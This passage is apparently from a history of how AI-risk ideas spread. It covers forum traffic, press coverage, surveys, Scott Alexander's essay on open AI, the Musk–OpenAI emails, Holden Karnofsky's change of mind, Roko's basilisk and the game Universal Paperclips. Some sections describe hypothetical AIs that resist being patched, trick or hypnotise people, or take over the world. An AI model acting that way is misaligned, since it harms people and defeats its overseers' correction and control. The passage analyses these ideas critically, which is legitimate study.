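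The total averages about 18,000 page views a day over the eight years, so the peak must have been well above the 15,000 a day mentioned earlier. Readership also fell less sharply than writing. One commenter read the charts as showing that page views were still no lower than in 2010, even if commenting had fallen below its 2010 level. Another pointed out that LessWrong still had five to ten times the traffic of the EA Forum.

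Many of the visitors had not come for AI. The most viewed post was "Don't Get Offended", with 681,000 views, which a commenter attributed to its high Google ranking for that phrase. Posts on happiness, procrastination and good textbooks came next, and none of the top twenty was mainly about AI. These figures show that AI risk could gain publicity while its old forum lost visitors, but not how many newcomers went to SSC or another part of the diaspora instead.

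### Celebrity or technical progress

Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's article. This timing counts against the idea that Bostrom, Musk and Hawking alone made AI risk famous. Fast and Horvitz called the cause of the rise unclear but pointed to two developments shortly before it. One was the revival of neural networks, or deep learning, which was making computers much better at recognising speech and images. The other was a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers discussed the long-term effects of their work, including possible loss of control.

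Horvitz had organised that meeting, so he was not a neutral judge of its importance. The meeting also had some connection to the rationalists' world. Khatchadourian reports that most of the researchers there were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and that some worried the meeting was a response to urgency created largely by transhumanists, the wider movement that included the Extropians. Bart Selman, who helped run it, described the mood as interesting but "all academic". In January 2015, Horvitz and Yudkowsky signed the same open letter.

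Technical progress could also have caused both the warnings and the coverage. Hawking and his co-authors cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as reasons to take the subject seriously. Khatchadourian thought *Superintelligence* may have provoked a strong response because everyday technology seemed increasingly intelligent. Worries about jobs also rose, even though Bostrom's book and Musk's tweets were mainly about other risks, which suggests that better machines made people more anxious about AI in general.

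Progress in AI alone does not explain why so many news stories were about extinction. ABC News would not normally report on a tweet about a philosophy book, but did so because the tweet was Musk's. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had made a similar case for general readers in 2013, when deep learning was already advancing, but did not attract comparable attention. The comparison is imperfect because Brundage (2015) considered Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature, and Musk recommended Barrat's book too. Progress in AI probably created the demand for stories, while famous people had considerable influence over when the stories about catastrophe appeared and whose argument they contained. Fast and Horvitz's counts are too small to estimate the size of either effect.

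### Researchers who thought the public was being misled

Many AI researchers disliked the attention. Khatchadourian wrote in late 2015 that people who dismissed the danger tended to work in the field, where systems could "barely guide robots to open doors". They thought famous outsiders were frightening the public about something implausible and distracting it from AI's near-term benefits and moral problems. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected even to calling it a debate, because he thought the believers were engaged in a kind of religion.

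*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such objections by two people who reject them, quotes a reply to the Mars comparison. According to the reply, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to settle Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe. The reply counters the claim that nobody needs to think about the problem yet, but it does not refute the sceptics' other claim, that the danger is unlikely.

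The complaint about outsiders was only partly fair. Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers, but Russell was, and he had signed his name beside Hawking's. David McAllester, who led the long-term panel at Asilomar, told Khatchadourian that being 99% certain of safety for fifty years "feels like hubris to me". But the researchers who signed the mild open letter had not endorsed Musk's talk of demons, and a reader who saw only the list of names might have thought they had. Khatchadourian partly blamed the setting, because the argument took place on blogs and in the popular press, under headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it. Regular readers of the New York Times would have seen more optimism than alarm, if Fast and Horvitz's ratings are right.

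### What Americans believed in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI in June 2018 and published the results as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Dafoe led a research centre within Bostrom's institute. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. Its effects were expected to be extremely bad, possibly including human extinction, by 12% of respondents, and bad on balance by another 22%. Another 21% expected them to be good on balance, and 5% extremely good.

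About a third of Americans expected harm from very capable AI, and roughly one in eight chose the answer that mentioned extinction. Because that answer was on the form, people could pick it without having heard of Bostrom or thought about the subject before, perhaps because they had seen films like *The Terminator*. The survey also came too late to show whether opinion had changed since 2013. Fast and Horvitz cite a British poll from around 2015 in which one in three people considered the rise of AI a threat to humanity. The country and the question were different, but the similar figure gives no sign that public alarm kept growing as Musk repeated his warnings.

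## Cases in which an idea can be traced

In a few cases, a lawsuit, a scandal, or a funder's habit of publishing its reasoning left enough documents to trace an idea from one person to the next. Polls and reader surveys cannot provide this information. These cases are not a fair sample of how ideas usually spread, because most conversations leave no record.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its co-chairs, Musk and the investor Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs controlled by many people would be safer than one, and that OpenAI would make its work available to everyone. Six days later, Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on Slate Star Codex.

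Levy had asked whether openness would help a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong person to worry about, because the question assumes that somebody can control a superintelligence. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first and so has the easier job. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, whose team would then have time to be careful. But if Dr. Good publishes everything along the way, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is run.

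This matters most if there is a hard takeoff, and Alexander's main evidence for one came from evolution. He estimated that it took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of evolutionary work, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100. If AI is similar, the hard part may be reaching the level of a cow, and the rest may come from simulating more neurons. Giving everyone an AI would then offer little protection, because the first useful AI would soon give way to one that nobody controlled.

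The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Human brains probably changed little in the tens of thousands of years between spears and nuclear weapons, so the progress must have come largely from knowledge that many people accumulated and shared. That is closer to Hanson's picture of AI progress than to one mind racing ahead.

Alexander also argued that powerful AI would be hard to control. He pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally suggested driving over a cliff, even after years of work and tens of millions of users. Google can patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched, and tests on a system as intelligent as a cow might not reveal how a superhuman one would behave. He accepted that if takeoff were slow and control easy, openness would do some good by stopping one company from gaining too much power. But he thought governments could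 deal with most such monopolies, and that the benefit was too small to justify risking extinction.

The Future of Life Institute republished Alexander's essay on its site. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had launched a petition for open AI, answered it in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique of the company, recommended Alexander's essay. These links show that people already interested in AI policy were reading the essay, and court documents show that it also reached the heads of the companies concerned.

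### The emails of 2 January 2016

Sixteen days after Alexander's essay appeared, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk. He linked to the essay for some of the more obvious points, said he was sure Musk had seen it, and asked for counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the email within six minutes to Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He summarised the essay as a worry that, in a hard takeoff, openness would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI, although Alexander's Dr. Amoral was careless rather than wicked. Sutskever did not dispute the reasoning. He wrote that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and that the "open" in OpenAI meant sharing the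 benefits, not necessarily the science. He added that, for the time being, sharing everything would help with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

The public learned of this because Musk sued. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's reply and Musk's "Yup" as evidence that Musk had never expected the company to give away its most advanced AI. The sender of the first email is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a document from the trial that names Hassabis. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

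A psychiatrist's blog post was circulating among senior people at two leading AI companies within about two weeks, and at least one of them engaged with its argument. The emails do not show that it changed a decision. Alexander ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had already told Musk in June 2015 that the founders would keep discussing which work to open-source. On 20 November, four weeks before the essay, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's public statements gave Alexander little reason to know about that proposal.

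Brockman took a similar position in March 2016, when a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach for now but might not remain so. The essay may have prompted Sutskever to spell out a view he already held.

It is even less clear that Alexander influenced Hassabis, who mentioned other important considerations and presumably had his own opinions about safety. Hassabis also had a commercial reason to dislike OpenAI's plans. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. The post was useful to Hassabis because it stated the problem clearly and he could expect Musk to know the post.

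### How a funder changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later led the Open Philanthropy Project, so his opinions could affect where a lot of money went. He also published his opinions at the time, so readers can check his later recollections against them.

Karnofsky first encountered the argument about AI risk in 2007 through readers of Overcoming Bias. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think Yudkowsky's institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

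Karnofsky explained why at length two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which used MIRI's name at the time. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed a safe goal for an all-powerful AI and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the AI on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

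His other main objection was that MIRI overlooked the difference between tools and agents. An agent works out which action would best serve its goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into taking that route. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work like this too, and that MIRI was adding to the danger by concentrating on agents. He also found the institute's record unimpressive. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, read a draft and largely agreed that the complaints were either correct or had no clear published answer. Karnofsky posted the piece only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

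By September 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarised the change and linked to his full account, a personal document called *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had given most weight to the fact that hardly any relevant experts endorsed MIRI's argument. He assumed they had strong objections that they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He came to suspect that many of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal in mind and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

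The reception of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's view the most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him. None of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 then persuaded him that there were no strong hidden objections. He did not treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom.

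Technical progress also helped change Karnofsky's views. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He also came to think that modern systems would be harder to inspect than he had assumed.

Karnofsky therefore first heard the argument through the rationalists' early circle, but seven years of hearing it did not make him a funder. He became one in large part because of how people outside that circle responded to a book from a university press. This is good evidence that the two channels worked together, at least for one influential person. Crediting only one of them would leave out either the book's effect or the people who had kept raising the subject.

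Karnofsky's inference from the lack of rebuttals is open to doubt, because researchers seldom write careful replies to claims they find silly. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, which would explain the lack of rebuttals but would also mean that few people were well placed to catch mistakes. He admitted that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

He also considered whether his friends had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, but thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor. He may be right, though people are poor judges of how their social circle influences them.

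The consequences are better documented than the causes. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and would get more senior staff time than any other cause. He gave at least a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but serious enough to work on. He later called his change of view a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to enter the field. He said in a talk at an Open Philanthropy event in 2017 that donors had given over $100 million on its recommendation in 2016, across all causes. The $500,000 for MIRI was a small part of that.

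### Roko's basilisk

Popular culture preserved less of the reasoning behind Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might try to get people to build it sooner by adopting a policy of punishing anyone who had known it could exist and had not helped. The threat could only influence people who had thought of it in advance, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone else. The argument therefore seemed dangerous to read, and people named it after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a look.

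The usual objection is that punishing people gains the AI nothing, because once it exists it cannot change the past. Roko relied on ideas about decision-making, popular on LessWrong, under which an agent can benefit from being the kind that keeps its commitments. Even under those ideas, the AI has no reason to threaten a person who would never give in. There is also no reason to single out this imaginary AI rather than one that punishes people who did help.

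Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. He later explained that he had not believed the argument worked, but objected to someone publishing an idea they thought could hurt readers. The ban made the basilisk far more famous than the post alone could have. In July 2014 the online magazine Slate introduced it to a general audience as "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time", and Pasick's article about Musk's tweets mentioned it the following month. The musician Grimes named a character in a 2015 video "Rococo Basilisk". In May 2018 gossip columns reported that she and Musk met because he had been about to make the same pun and found that she had already made it.

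The route from the forum to the press is clear, because the articles named LessWrong. But they included little of the case for AI risk. Roko's basilisk punishes particular people for what they did, unlike a paperclip maximiser, which kills people out of indifference. Readers learned that a superintelligence might be very powerful, but not why it is difficult to give one a good goal. They also learned that the story had apparently frightened some people on the forum. This probably put some readers off the subject, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

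### Universal Paperclips

The game designer Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Game Center, released the browser game *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017. Lantz, a frequent visitor to LessWrong, credited Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment as the game's source. About 450,000 people played the game in its first eleven days, many more than had answered any survey of the diaspora.

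The player acts as the AI and starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time. Sales pay for automatic machines and marketing. The AI gets more processors and memory as it earns people's trust, for example by curing cancer. Eventually it releases hypnotic drones, takes over from humanity and converts the Earth, and then the rest of the universe, into paperclips.

Much more of the argument survives in Lantz's game than in the basilisk case. The player gathers money, computing power and trust because they help to make paperclips, which is Bostrom's point about intermediate goals. Nobody in the game has to be evil, and the player cures cancer only as a step in the plan. Lantz also included a version of the control problem from the AI's side. The player sends out probes that copy themselves, but some of the copies drift from the original goal and the player has to fight them.

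Universal Paperclips does not explain how its AI got its goal of making paperclips. Someone may have given the AI careless instructions, or the goal may have gone wrong in training. The game also gives no reason to think that anything like its scenario will happen. Hundreds of thousands of people played through that scenario for a few hours, but it is unknown how many took it as a warning.

### Persuasion or organised promotion

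In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and several co-authors offered a broader explanation, studying AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. An abstract of Ahmed's talk at CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, lists four ways the community produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They claim that these reinforce one another. A student might find the forums, get advice on entering the field, win a prize for a piece of research and post it where the next student will read it. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the ideas with them.

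Participants more often describe people encountering an argument and finding that it held up. Karnofsky came to see AI risk as a major example of effective altruists noticing an important issue early. Alexander's experiment gives some support to this account of persuasion by argument, since readers were slightly more worried after reading unsigned essays, although they already read his blog.

The two accounts are compatible, because a persuasive argument may still need someone to pay for the conference where people hear it. Karnofsky found the Puerto Rico conference convincing, and the Future of Life Institute had organised it to bring AI researchers together with people worried about the danger. But money also affects who goes on to develop the argument, which makes it hard to credit the argument alone. Donors who think the danger is real have much more reason to fund research into it than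 donors who think it imaginary have to fund rebuttals, so the published work can lean one way without anyone acting in bad faith.

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority only in 2016, so its grants cannot have caused the publicity of 2014. Ahmed and her co-authors' account fits the field's later growth better. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million towards groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

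### Whether the origins count against the ideas

The article in Transformer, a publication that gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, mainly criticizes how closed the field has become. Funders and researchers often live near each other, work together and date each other, and many researchers publish on LessWrong instead of in journals. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article also gives two arguments for informal publishing, that it is fast and that peer review in computer science is often poor.

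The argument reached a wider public in September 2026, after a Twitter thread by the AI researcher Jacob Coxon set off widespread alarm about AI. Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, published *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* on the site. He called the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. Marshall had "a lot of pause" because so many people predicting catastrophe came from that world, but he added that AI was not necessarily fine just because these ideas were absurd.

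Marshall was right to separate where an idea came from and whether it is true. Whether a powerful AI would be dangerous doesn't depend on whether the first people to worry about it also wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. But an idea's origin does matter when the evidence for it is that many people believe it. Agreement among ten researchers is strong evidence if they reached their conclusion separately, but counts for little more than one opinion if nine of them took it from the tenth. Someone who has checked each step of the argument about intermediate goals doesn't need to know who first posted it, but someone relying on a list of worried experts should ask how many of them learned from the same few writers.

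The more useful test is how well a field checks its claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Ten papers are a small sample for judging a field, and Navaie coded them alone. Navaie also did not code a matching set of ordinary AI papers, so the result cannot show whether safety researchers check one another's work less than other AI researchers do.
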